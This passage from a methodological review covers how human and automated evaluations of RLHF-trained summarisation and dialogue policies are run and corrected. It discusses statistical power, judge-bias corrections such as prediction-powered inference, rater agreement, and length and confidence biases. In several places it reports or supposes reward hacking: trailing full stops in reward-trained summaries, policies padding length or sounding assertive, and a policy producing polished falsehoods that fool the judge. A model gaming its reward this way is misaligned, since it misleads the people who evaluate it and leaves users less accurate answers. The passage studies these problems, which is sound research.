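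With 200 dialogue prompts and half the comparisons tied, a true lead of 10 points would reach significance only about half the time. With 100 summary prompts and few ties, a true lead would have to be about 27 points or more to reach significance at least 80% of the time.

Small samples also exaggerate the leads that reach significance. Suppose the true lead is 5 points and a researcher compares 200 pairs, half of them ties. The standard error is 5 points, so an observed lead is significant only if it is at least 9.8 points, about double the true lead. About 17% of such experiments would find a lead that large. If researchers publish mainly significant results, most of the leads they publish will be exaggerated.

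Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that language research often ran this risk. They examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a leading conference on language processing, in which people rated outputs on a scale. Of these, 69% used 100 items or fewer and 18% used more than 200. The most common design had three raters and 100 items. In simulations based on several large rating datasets, that design usually lacked the power to detect a true difference smaller than a fifth of the scale.

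The simulations allowed for raters who differ in how harsh they are and what they care about. Treating raters as interchangeable, as the simple formula above does, tends to overstate power. Card and colleagues could not check many of the published experiments in detail because 34% didn't report how many ratings each item received.

Later papers recommended better planning. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a reporting template, has a field for the result of a power calculation and a link to the script used for it. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a median of 100 items per human evaluation, which is also the number of summaries in the AdvPO comparison. It also points out that the outputs of good models differ less often and more subtly, so evaluations need more judgements as models improve.

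### Why a larger sample cannot correct the judge

Suppose an evaluation compares a new model with an old one on 200 prompts. The judge is consistent on 120 pairs, preferring the new model in 80 and the old one in 40. People decide the remaining 80, preferring the new model in 35, the old one in 25, and neither in 20. The reported lead for the new model is 25 points, with a 95% interval of 12 to 38.

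Suppose that people, if asked, would have upheld 60% of the judge's verdicts favoring the new model and 90% of those favoring the old one, and reversed the rest.

| Pairs | Number | Wins minus losses, protocol | Wins minus losses, people label everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge consistently prefers the new model | 80 | +80 | +16 |
| Judge consistently prefers the old model | 40 | −40 | −32 |
| Judge has no consistent preference | 80 | +10 | +10 |
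| All | 200 | +50 | −6 |
| Net win rate | | +25 points | −3 points |

People slightly prefer the old model, but their verdict lies far outside the protocol's interval. With 20,000 pairs in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 24 and 26 points and still be centered on the wrong value.

The protocol therefore estimates a mixture of the judge's preferences on pairs where the judge is consistent and people's preferences on the rest. If $c$ is the share of consistent pairs, and $J$ and $H$ are the net win rates that the judge and people would give on those pairs, the bias is $c(J-H)$. In the example, that is $0.6\times(33.3+13.3)$, or 28 points.

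Errors in both directions don't generally cancel. If people upheld 80% of the judge's verdicts for each model, the full human result would be 17 points instead of 25. This is because the judge preferred the new model more often and so made more errors in that model's favour.

The same reasoning can be used to roughly test published results. On summaries, the contrastive policy led the supervised baseline by 29 points, and all 61 of its wins came from GPT-4's consistent verdicts. If people had reversed 15 of those wins, the lead would have disappeared. GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time on MT-Bench. At that rate, people would have reversed about nine wins, and the lead would have been about 11 points.

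Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) warn in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that letting judges abstain when unsure can introduce another bias if abstention depends on how well the evaluated model did.

### Auditing a sample of consistent verdicts

The simplest remedy is to send some of the consistent pairs to people at random. Each audited pair then stands in for others like it. Let $\hat Y_i$ be the judge's verdict on pair $i$, with 0 for no consistent preference, and let $Y_i$ be the human verdict. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the researchers send the pair to people, and $R_i$ be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The corrected net win rate over $N$ pairs is

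$$\hat d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat Y_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\left(Y_i-\hat Y_i\right)\right]$$

In the example, researchers might audit 20 of the 80 verdicts for the new model and 10 of the 40 for the old one, so $\pi_i$ is 1/4. On average, people would reverse eight of the 20 and one of the 10. Each reversal changes the total by −2 if the verdict was for the new model and by +2 if it was for the old one. The correction from the audited verdicts is therefore −14, or −56 after multiplying by four. Adding that to the protocol's total of +50 gives −6, the full human result.

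The original protocol sets $\pi_i$ to 1 for inconsistent pairs and 0 for consistent ones. No weighting can correct for this, because the inconsistent pairs are harder and can't represent the consistent ones, however many there are. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, trace such corrections to survey sampling and missing-data methods. They also warn that simply mixing a few human labels into many AI labels generally doesn't remove the bias.

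An unbiased estimate may still be imprecise. The audited protocol in the example uses 110 human labels, 80 of them on inconsistent pairs, and has a standard error of about 10.6 points. If people had instead labelled 110 pairs drawn at random from all 200, ignoring the judge, the standard error would have been 9.0 points. The protocol puts too many labels on the inconsistent pairs and too few on the consistent verdicts, where this judge's mistakes add a lot to the standard error.

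With a better judge, the audited protocol would instead be more precise than the random sample. If people upheld 95% of the consistent verdicts, its standard error would be 7.7 points, against 8.8 for the random sample. So sending doubtful cases to people is an efficient use of labels when the judge is nearly always right about the others, but an audit is needed to establish that the judge is that accurate.

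### Control variates and prediction-powered inference

Researchers can also label a random sample of all pairs and use the judge to improve the estimate. Suppose people label 200 random pairs and prefer the old model by 5 points. The judge prefers the new model by 17 points on the same pairs and by 20 points on 2,000 others. By the judge's measure, the labelled sample was slightly unfavourable to the new model, so the human result should shift a little toward the new model.

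With $n$ labelled pairs and $M$ pairs that only the judge has seen, the adjusted estimate is

$$\hat d_\lambda=\bar Y_n+\lambda\left(\bar{\hat Y}_M-\bar{\hat Y}_n\right)$$

where the bars denote averages. With $\lambda$ at 0.4, the result is −5 + 0.4 × (20 − 17), or −3.8 points. The judge's overall bias affects both of its averages equally and therefore drops out, so even a badly biased judge doesn't bias the estimate. Statisticians call a helper measurement of this kind a *control variate*.

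*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) originally set $\lambda$ to 1, which gives −2 in the example. In that form, it takes the judge's average on the large set and adds the average difference between human and judge on the labelled set. Its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)}{M}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-\hat Y)}{n}$$

compared with $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$ for the human labels alone. PPI therefore saves labels only if

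$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)}>\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{n}{M}\right)$$

The left side is the slope of a line that predicts the human verdict from the judge's. With a large supply of judge verdicts, the slope must exceed one half for PPI to improve on the human labels alone. The judge in the example has a slope of 0.44, so PPI would raise the standard error from 6.7 points to 7.2.

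A later version, PPI++, avoids this by adjusting $\lambda$ to how well the judge predicts people. The best value is the slope divided by $1+n/M$, and the variance is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{\rho^2}{1+n/M}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. This is never larger than the variance from human labels alone, provided the researchers know the best $\lambda$. In practice they estimate it from the labelled pairs, which introduces a small bias that soon becomes negligible as the sample grows. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.35 and the standard error falls from 6.7 to 6.3 points, as if people had labelled 224 pairs instead of 200.

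As the number of judge verdicts $M$ grows, the share of human labels saved approaches $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between judge and human labels. Once $M$ is large, more verdicts add almost nothing, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels. A correlation of 0.35 saves at most 12% of the labels, and halving the number of labels requires a correlation of at least 0.71.

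The adjustment would work even if the judge were the reward model used to train the policy, the same model whose scores are in doubt. But overoptimisation would probably weaken the correlation between that model's scores and human verdicts, so the adjustment would save fewer human labels.

### The measured savings are modest

*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) tested control variates on news summaries and answers to questions, using the automatic metrics of the time and about 10,000 human judgements. The method cut the cost by only 7–13%. The paper also proved that no unbiased method could guarantee a lower variance with the same metric.

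Part of the difficulty was that human ratings are noisy. If $\gamma$ is the variance between raters of the same output divided by the variance in quality between outputs, and $\rho$ is now the metric's correlation with the average rating, the cost falls by a factor of

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma}$$

For ratings of overall summary quality, $\gamma$ was 1.0, so even a perfect metric could only have halved the cost. Giving the raters a clearer task helped more. When workers edited each summary until it was good and the researchers measured the amount of editing, $\gamma$ fell to 0.36, but each edited summary cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating.

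More recent judges have done little better on open-ended comparisons. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) used human votes from MT-Bench and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two chatbots. They averaged the saving over all pairs of chatbots with at least 100 votes.

| Judge | Labels saved, Chatbot Arena | Labels saved, MT-Bench |
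|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM, 8-billion-parameter reward model | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Skywork, 8-billion-parameter reward model | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork, further trained on human votes | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| GRM, 2-billion-parameter reward model | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM, further trained on human votes | 17.1% | 10.9% |

The further training used only votes on other chatbots, as a developer would have to do with a new model. In repeated simulated evaluations, the savings closely matched the squared correlation. A developer can therefore estimate the savings from a small pilot sample before paying for a full evaluation.

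Dorner and colleagues proved a more general limit for tasks with right and wrong answers. If the judge agrees with the correct score no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The limit matters most for new models, which may well be better than any available judge. It doesn't apply directly to close comparisons between two models, because a model that wins 55% of its comparisons would meet the condition only if the judge agreed with people 55% of the time or less.

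On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, Dorner and colleagues found that the best possible savings approached half the labels for some models but never exceeded half. This is far more than the 12% in the table, probably because they pooled each model's comparisons with all its opponents. A judge's verdicts easily reflect that a model tends to beat weak opponents and lose to strong ones. This raises their correlation with human labels but doesn't help compare two particular policies. The 12% figure is therefore the better guide for experiments like AdvPO's.

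A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge approves 90% of its answers at random. The judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time and its approval rate matches the model's accuracy, but its verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct. Agreement is also a poor measure of bias. According to Dorner and colleagues, a judge with 85% agreement can misstate a model's score by up to 15 points in either direction.

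### Corrected intervals on recent models

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested whether corrected results are trustworthy. They took 414 to 494 human votes from Chatbot Arena on each of three contests between Claude Opus 4 and another model, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They kept only a random 10% of the human votes, as if the rest were unavailable, and computed 90% intervals. They repeated this 1,000 times with new samples.

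| Method | How often the interval contained the full human result | Average width of the interval, in win-rate points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | From 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the contest | – |
| PPI++ and two equivalent methods | Close to 90% | 27–30 |
| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 35–44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 76–96 |

The uncorrected intervals never contained the human result for either judge in the contest with Qwen3-235B. GPT-5.2 did very well in the contest with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only because its errors happened to cancel out. Someone with only the judge's verdicts could not have told these cases apart.

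The Rogan-Gladen method, which comes from medical testing, estimates the judge's error rates and solves for the true win rate. If $p$ is the share of comparisons that the judge awards to Claude, $q_1$ is its accuracy when people prefer Claude, and $q_0$ is its accuracy when they prefer the opponent, the estimate is

$$\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

A judge that guesses at random has accuracies that add up to 1, which makes the denominator zero. For both judges in the Qwen contest, the sum was only 1.14, so the method divided by 0.14 and made every error in the numerator about seven times larger. PPI avoids this amplification because it does not divide by that denominator.

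The experiment is strong evidence that a few dozen random human labels can correct a judge's bias, but not that using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed. The ordinary formula gives a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide from the 41 to 49 human votes alone, which is slightly narrower than the best corrected intervals. The judge's labels correlated so weakly with the voters' that one would expect little improvement from adding them.

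These methods also need adaptation when people label smaller units than the ones being scored. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) deals with this problem in search, where people judge single documents but each score is for a whole query. The same problem would arise if people labeled single turns but each score was for a whole conversation.

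### Labels from one policy may not fit the next

The judge's bias can change with the model under evaluation, so a correction measured once may not be valid for later policies, although reusing it would require far fewer human labels. Dorner and colleagues describe a judge that scores yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and models that correctly answer every question the judge does. Such models can improve further only on questions the judge gets wrong, and the judge marks each of those improvements as an error. It therefore ranks the models in reverse order of accuracy.

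A correction estimated from an early checkpoint could fail in the same way later in training. If a policy learns to produce polished falsehoods that fool the judge, human labels on its earlier, plainer responses will not reveal the problem. Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled pairs are a random sample of the pairs under evaluation and leave such shifts to future work.

Xia and colleagues correct for known shifts when they use human and AI labels to train a policy. They weight each human-labelled pair by how much more likely the model of interest was to produce the two responses than the model that produced them. If the model of interest was three times as likely to produce one response and twice as likely to produce the other, the pair gets a weight of 6.

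This works only if the two models produce similar responses. At a KL divergence of 20 from the supervised baseline, a typical response from the policy is about $e^{20}$ (almost 500 million) times as likely under the policy as under the baseline. No realistic collection of baseline responses would include anything like it. To track how human preference changes through training, a developer therefore needs new human labels at each checkpoint.

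Even with fresh labels, all these corrections adjust the judge's verdict to match what the labellers say. Dorner and colleagues point out that their results also apply when crowdworkers replace the judge and experts supply the ground truth. If most crowdworkers consistently miss the same kind of mistake, their majority verdict needs correcting too.

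## How human comparisons of summaries and dialogue are run, and how far raters agree

Researchers choose what raters see, what question they answer, how much training they get and how many of them judge each item. These choices partly determine how many mistakes raters catch, and any of them can change the reported win rate even if the responses stay the same.

### Choices, scores and ties

Researchers can ask raters to choose between two responses or to score each one separately. A choice is easy to make, but it doesn't show whether either response is good or why the rater preferred one. When the question is how to get the smell out of gym shoes, one rater may prefer a two-sentence answer because it is concise, and another a list of seven tips because it is complete. In *HELM Instruct*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2024) therefore had evaluators score single responses from 1 to 5 on five written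 criteria, including completeness and conciseness. Even so, scores from two groups of crowdworkers and two language models correlated only moderately, at 0.48 to 0.72 depending on the pair of evaluators. They disagreed most about conciseness and understandability.

Narrower questions can increase agreement between raters. In *Safe RLHF*, a 2023 paper on training for helpfulness and safety as separate goals, crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged the two qualities separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

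Researchers also have to decide whether to allow ties. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary RLHF with RLAIF, in which a language model supplies the preferences that train the reward model. Its raters ranked responses from best to worst, with no ties allowed. If raters choose at random between equally good responses, forcing a choice doesn't change the expected net win rate. But suppose that 40% of pairs are equally good, that the new policy always writes the longer response, and that raters forced to choose within those pairs pick the longer one 70% of the time. The new policy then gains 0.4 × (70 − 30), or 16 points of net win rate, from pairs on which it is no better. For harmlessness, where many responses were equally safe, raters instead labeled each response as harmful or harmless.

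### Blinding, random order and cleaned outputs

Raters who know which system wrote a response may judge the system instead of the text. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), which compares assistants that carry out tasks for users, hid the models' identities and showed the dialogues in random order. Random order keeps any preference for the first dialogue from systematically helping one system, though it doesn't remove the preference.

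Raters can still recognise a policy from the text itself. Lee and colleagues noticed that summaries from both reward-trained policies often ended in extra full stops or spaces, possibly because of reward hacking. They deleted these before the evaluation so that raters would concentrate on the content, which also removed a clue that raters could have used to recognise the policies.

If researchers clean up the policy's outputs, raters judge better text than the policy produces. Removing a stray full stop hardly matters, but removing repeated sentences or needless disclaimers would hide faults that the evaluation is meant to find.

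### How OpenAI trained its summary labellers

In an earlier project, labellers had been satisfied with summaries that the researchers thought poor. To avoid repeating this, Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few labellers, and only then wrote instructions for a larger group. New labellers went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

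The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, conciseness, and matching its style. Before reading the post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. They then marked their preference on a nine-point scale of confidence. In separate accuracy ratings, a summary that added anything not in the post could score at most 5 out of 7, so the tenant's summary with "illegally" would have lost points.

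The researchers kept supervising the labellers after training. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement and discuss disputed cases. They also answered labellers' questions in a chat room, held video calls, and dismissed the weakest labellers. They paid by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. Bai and colleagues likewise found it easier to encourage good work on a platform where they could pay by the hour than on one that paid per task, although the per-task platform produced data much faster.

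On a set of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had labelled heavily themselves, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). The difference could easily be chance. Training the labellers seems to have largely closed the gap between them and the researchers, but it would also have taught them to miss whatever the researchers missed.

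Agreement depended on which summaries were compared. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time on two summaries from the same reward-trained policy, but about 80% when one came from the supervised baseline and the other from a person. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the original disagreement probably came from researchers overlooking something, though people who discuss a case may also defer to each other.

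Most training comparisons had only one label. Where three were available, taking the most common answer raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the labellers had departed from the researchers' choices independently of each other, a majority of three would have agreed with them

$$0.72^3+3\times0.72^2\times0.28\approx 81\%$$

of the time. The smaller improvement suggests that labellers tended to depart from the researchers on the same pairs, which adding more raters would not correct.

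### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who flip coins to choose between two summaries will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each option. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, two crowdworkers judged each of 175 pairs of dialogues. Leaving out ties, they agreed 65.1% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa is (0.651 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.30, which is less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With ties included, they agreed 47.4% of the time and kappa was 0.19.

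The correction matters even more when one label is rare. Suppose two raters check 100 replies for harmful content. Both flag one reply, each flags four more that the other passes, and neither flags the remaining 91. They agree on 92% of the replies, but raters flagging 5% at random would agree on 90.5%. Kappa is therefore only 0.16, and the raters agreed on just one of the nine replies that either of them flagged. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) found the same pattern among three language models used as annotators. It also cites 0.60 as a common threshold for strong agreement and notes that many texts recommend 0.80.

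Different corrections for chance can give very different results. For the same 100 replies, a measure called Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement at only 9.5% and gives a value of 0.91. A reader therefore can't compare an AC1 from one study with a kappa from another.

Lee and colleagues used another measure, Kendall's W, because their raters ranked several responses at once. It compares each response's total rank with the total it would have if all responses did equally well. If two raters rank three responses A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the totals are 4, 5 and 9, and W is 0.78. In the study, three people ranked each of about 2,000 sets of responses, and W ranged from 0.6 to 0.7 across several rounds of evaluation.

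W runs from 0 to 1, but three raters who rank at random score about 0.33 on average. With $m$ raters and no ties, the average rank correlation between two raters is

$$\bar\rho=\frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

so a W of 0.6 to 0.7 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.40 to 0.55. Lee and colleagues call this a reasonable level of agreement, which seems fair, but individual rankings still varied a lot.

### Agreement on dialogue

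For the HH dataset, Bai and colleagues supervised their raters much less closely than OpenAI did. They let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. At first, about 20 workers produced some 80% of the data. The researchers chose which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied the workers' conversations were, reasoning that good writers would also be good judges.

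Bai and colleagues later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs and found about 63% agreement, which they considered poor. Their largest reward model agreed with them slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, which is possible because a reward model learns from many workers and can average out some of their individual quirks.

Other projects found higher agreement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports 72.6% agreement among about 40 screened contractors and 77.3% among a separate group who had produced no training data. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 58 experts, mostly graduate students, compared two-turn conversations. With ties included, they agreed 63% of the time on the first turn and 67% on the second. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026),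 three raters compared each of 400 pairs of responses from a dementia-care assistant. Their Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.52.

| Study | Comparison | Raw agreement, no ties | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries, labellers with researchers | 77% | 0.54* |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries, researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46* |
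| Bai and colleagues | Dialogue, researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 0.26* |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | First turn, experts | 81% | 0.62* |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | Second turn, experts | 82% | 0.64* |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | Whole dialogues, crowdworkers | 65.1% | 0.30 |

The values with an asterisk follow from the kappa formula if chance agreement is 50%.

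The table doesn't show that people always agree less about dialogue than about summaries. The experts probably agreed so often largely because the models ranged from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, which must have made many comparisons easy. Two checkpoints from the same training run are far more alike, so agreement on them is likely to be closer to the 65% that OpenAI's researchers reached on their hardest summaries.

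### Why helpfulness is harder to agree on

A summary has a source text, a fixed purpose and, in the Reddit dataset, a narrow range of lengths. An open-ended request often has none of these, so raters must first guess what the user wanted. The crowdworkers in the persona study had an even harder task because they had to judge which assistant another person would find more satisfying.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined why raters disagree about open-ended requests. They used two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Raters' preferences clearly diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The kappas, weighted by the size of each disagreement, were 0.27 and 0.39 respectively. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the causes of disagreement, allowing more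 than one per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

More than 75% of the disagreements involved the amount of detail, the technical level or an unclear request. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response was 356 words long and the other 53. Neither length is wrong. A majority vote on such a pair records the more common taste, and a new group of raters could easily reverse it. When the disagreement involves an error, one rater may have seen a mistake that another missed, and a majority vote can side with those who missed it.

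Reward models tend to lose information about how far raters agree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one on MultiPref's majority labels and tested it on pairs that most raters had called ties. On average, it gave the response it scored higher a 66% chance of winning, compared with 79% on pairs where the raters agreed on a winner. Its predictions were about as decisive on pairs where preferences diverged as on pairs with high agreement. A policy trained on such a reward could raise its score a lot by adopting a style that many users dislike.

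### Training on disputed comparisons

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used OpenAI's summary comparisons to test whether pairs with low rater agreement should be discarded before training a reward model. Raters voted 22 to 0 on some pairs and split 11 to 11 on others. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each, one with high agreement, one with low agreement, one with a spread of agreement levels, and one selected at random.

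The reward model trained on the spread was the most accurate on 1,267 held-out pairs, and the one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst. The researchers also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries:

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
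| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Measured by rank correlation, models trained on pairs with a range of rater agreement did best on coherence and relevance, but much worse on factual consistency than models trained on high-agreement pairs. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that models mostly learn superficial features from these easier pairs, which doesn't explain why training on them worked best for factual consistency.

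The experiment supports keeping some difficult pairs, but it is weaker evidence on whether a carefully chosen spread beats a random sample. The held-out pairs were a random sample with mixed agreement, which may have favoured training sets with a similar mix. The researchers also trained policies on the four rewards, but judged them by ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues had found that ROUGE agreed with labellers only about half the time, no better than chance, on summaries from their reward-trained policy.

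### Length

Longer responses often win, either because they contain more useful information or because they look more thorough. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues recognised improvements that lengthened a summary about 89% of the time, as often as people did, but often missed those that shortened one. People also did somewhat worse on the shortening edits, perhaps because those were smaller improvements, but the reward model's accuracy fell further, which looks like bias. Automated judges have the same weakness. When *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* padded answers with repetitive lists, all the judges it tested were somewhat susceptible, though GPT-4 was far less so than the rest.

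A policy that learns to write longer responses can therefore get higher ratings from the reward model, the judge and the human raters. Their agreement would look like independent confirmation even if length had influenced all three.

One remedy is to compute a *length-matched* win rate, which uses only pairs of similar length. This needs few assumptions, but it discards data, and the remaining pairs may be unusual. A *length-adjusted* win rate uses every pair and fits a curve to the raters' choices:

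$$P(A\text{ preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\ln(L_A/L_B))}}$$

Here $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of the two responses, $b$ measures how much raters favour length, and $a$ measures policy A's advantage after accounting for length. If the lengths are equal, the logarithm is zero and only $a$ matters. For example, if $a$ is 0.4 and $b$ is 2, policy A wins 60% of comparisons at equal length and 70% when its responses are 25% longer.

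Stiennon and colleagues used this form of adjustment. For their larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, it lowered the win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between that policy and the supervised model of the same size. They also compared summaries of similar length, and the policy beat the supervised model across the whole range of lengths.

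Lee and colleagues fitted a similar curve using the plain ratio of summary lengths. Summaries averaged 164 characters for their RLAIF model, 161 for RLHF and 132 for the supervised baseline.

| Comparison | Summaries: raw win rate | Adjusted | Helpful dialogue: raw win rate | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
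| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Correcting for length removed more than half of each policy's lead over the baseline on summaries, but much less on dialogue. On both tasks, the two kinds of feedback still performed about equally well. On a third dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither method showed a meaningful improvement over the baseline after the correction.

Adjusting for length can also remove real differences in quality. A longer summary of the tenant's post may beat a shorter one because it mentions the missing inventory, but the curve can't distinguish those extra words from padding. The raw win rate shows whether people prefer what the policy writes, and the adjusted rate estimates whether they would still prefer it at equal length.

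In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers gave the first three sentences of news articles an average of 6.23 out of 7, and human-written reference summaries only 5.54. The opening sentences were longer, at 475 characters against 314. Each extra 100 characters added about 0.34 points, so at equal length the openings would have scored about 5.68, still slightly ahead. The researchers suspected a labelling error and read 143 of the judgements. In 20 of them, labellers had preferred the opening sentences by at least 3 points. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 included information that wasn't in the article, so the labellers' preference was reasonable.

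### Confident answers hide errors

Style can also stop raters from noticing mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the raters. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the responses, another marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive they sounded. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error.

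Crowdworkers missed some factual errors, and missed more when the response sounded confident. They marked more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The researchers knew what they were testing, and their labels aren't perfectly reliable. Still, the result is strong evidence that tone affects how people judge facts, because the same models produced the responses being compared.

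Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). Training a policy on rewards based on such scores could therefore make it sound more certain without making it more accurate. Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that this happens. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere at the same rated quality, but the two models also differed in other ways.

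Ordinary attention checks would not have revealed the problem, because raters can pass them and still judge accuracy badly. The researchers included responses that belonged to a different prompt, and raters scored these lower more than 97% of the time. But the raters also marked them as less factual, although answering the wrong prompt does not make a statement false. They seem to have let a general impression influence their answers to specific questions.

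### Crowdworkers who use language models

Crowdworkers' reliability remains a problem in recent studies. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support users' control over their own decisions, had 468 crowdworkers assess 900 responses, with about five assessments per response. Despite attention checks, agreement between one worker and the average of the others was only 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. The researchers reviewed cases where the workers and the automated judge disagreed, and tended to agree with the judge. They suggest that workers may have lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time on each response.

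Some workers may also pass the task to a language model. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowdworkers. Of the 100 with experience of such studies, 44 had noticed workers using language models, as had 60% of those with more than five years' experience. They cite earlier studies that estimated that 30–40% of workers do this. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using generative AI for parts of it.

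These figures concern written answers, and workers may have less reason to use a model when they only have to click on the better response. But such use would also be harder to detect. The most common warning signs in the survey were an AI-like writing style, which a click can't show, and unusually fast completion. Velutharambath and colleagues found that researchers often relied on warnings and attention checks, but it is unclear how well these work against model use.

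Raters in human-assisted evaluation may rely on another automated judge instead of deciding for themselves. If GPT-4 contradicts itself on a pair and the rater asks a similar chatbot to decide, the rater's verdict adds little independent evidence.

Merely showing raters a model's opinion can have a similar effect. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective labelling tasks. People who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them, and they felt more confident but worked no faster. Models tested against these labels appeared far more accurate than when tested against labels from people who saw no suggestions.

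## How well automated judges match human raters

The case for automated judges rests on their cost, consistency and agreement with people. They are consistent with each other on some tasks. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of how well models follow long conversations, three judges made 77,481 decisions and agreed 94.1% of the time. They differed in leniency but ranked the tested models almost identically. Judges that agree may still share an error, so researchers validate them against human labels.

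### Comparing a judge with people

To validate an automated judge, researchers measure how often its verdicts match labels from people who haven't seen those verdicts. They usually compare this rate with how often people agree with each other. If the two rates are similar, they treat the judge as a substitute for a human rater.

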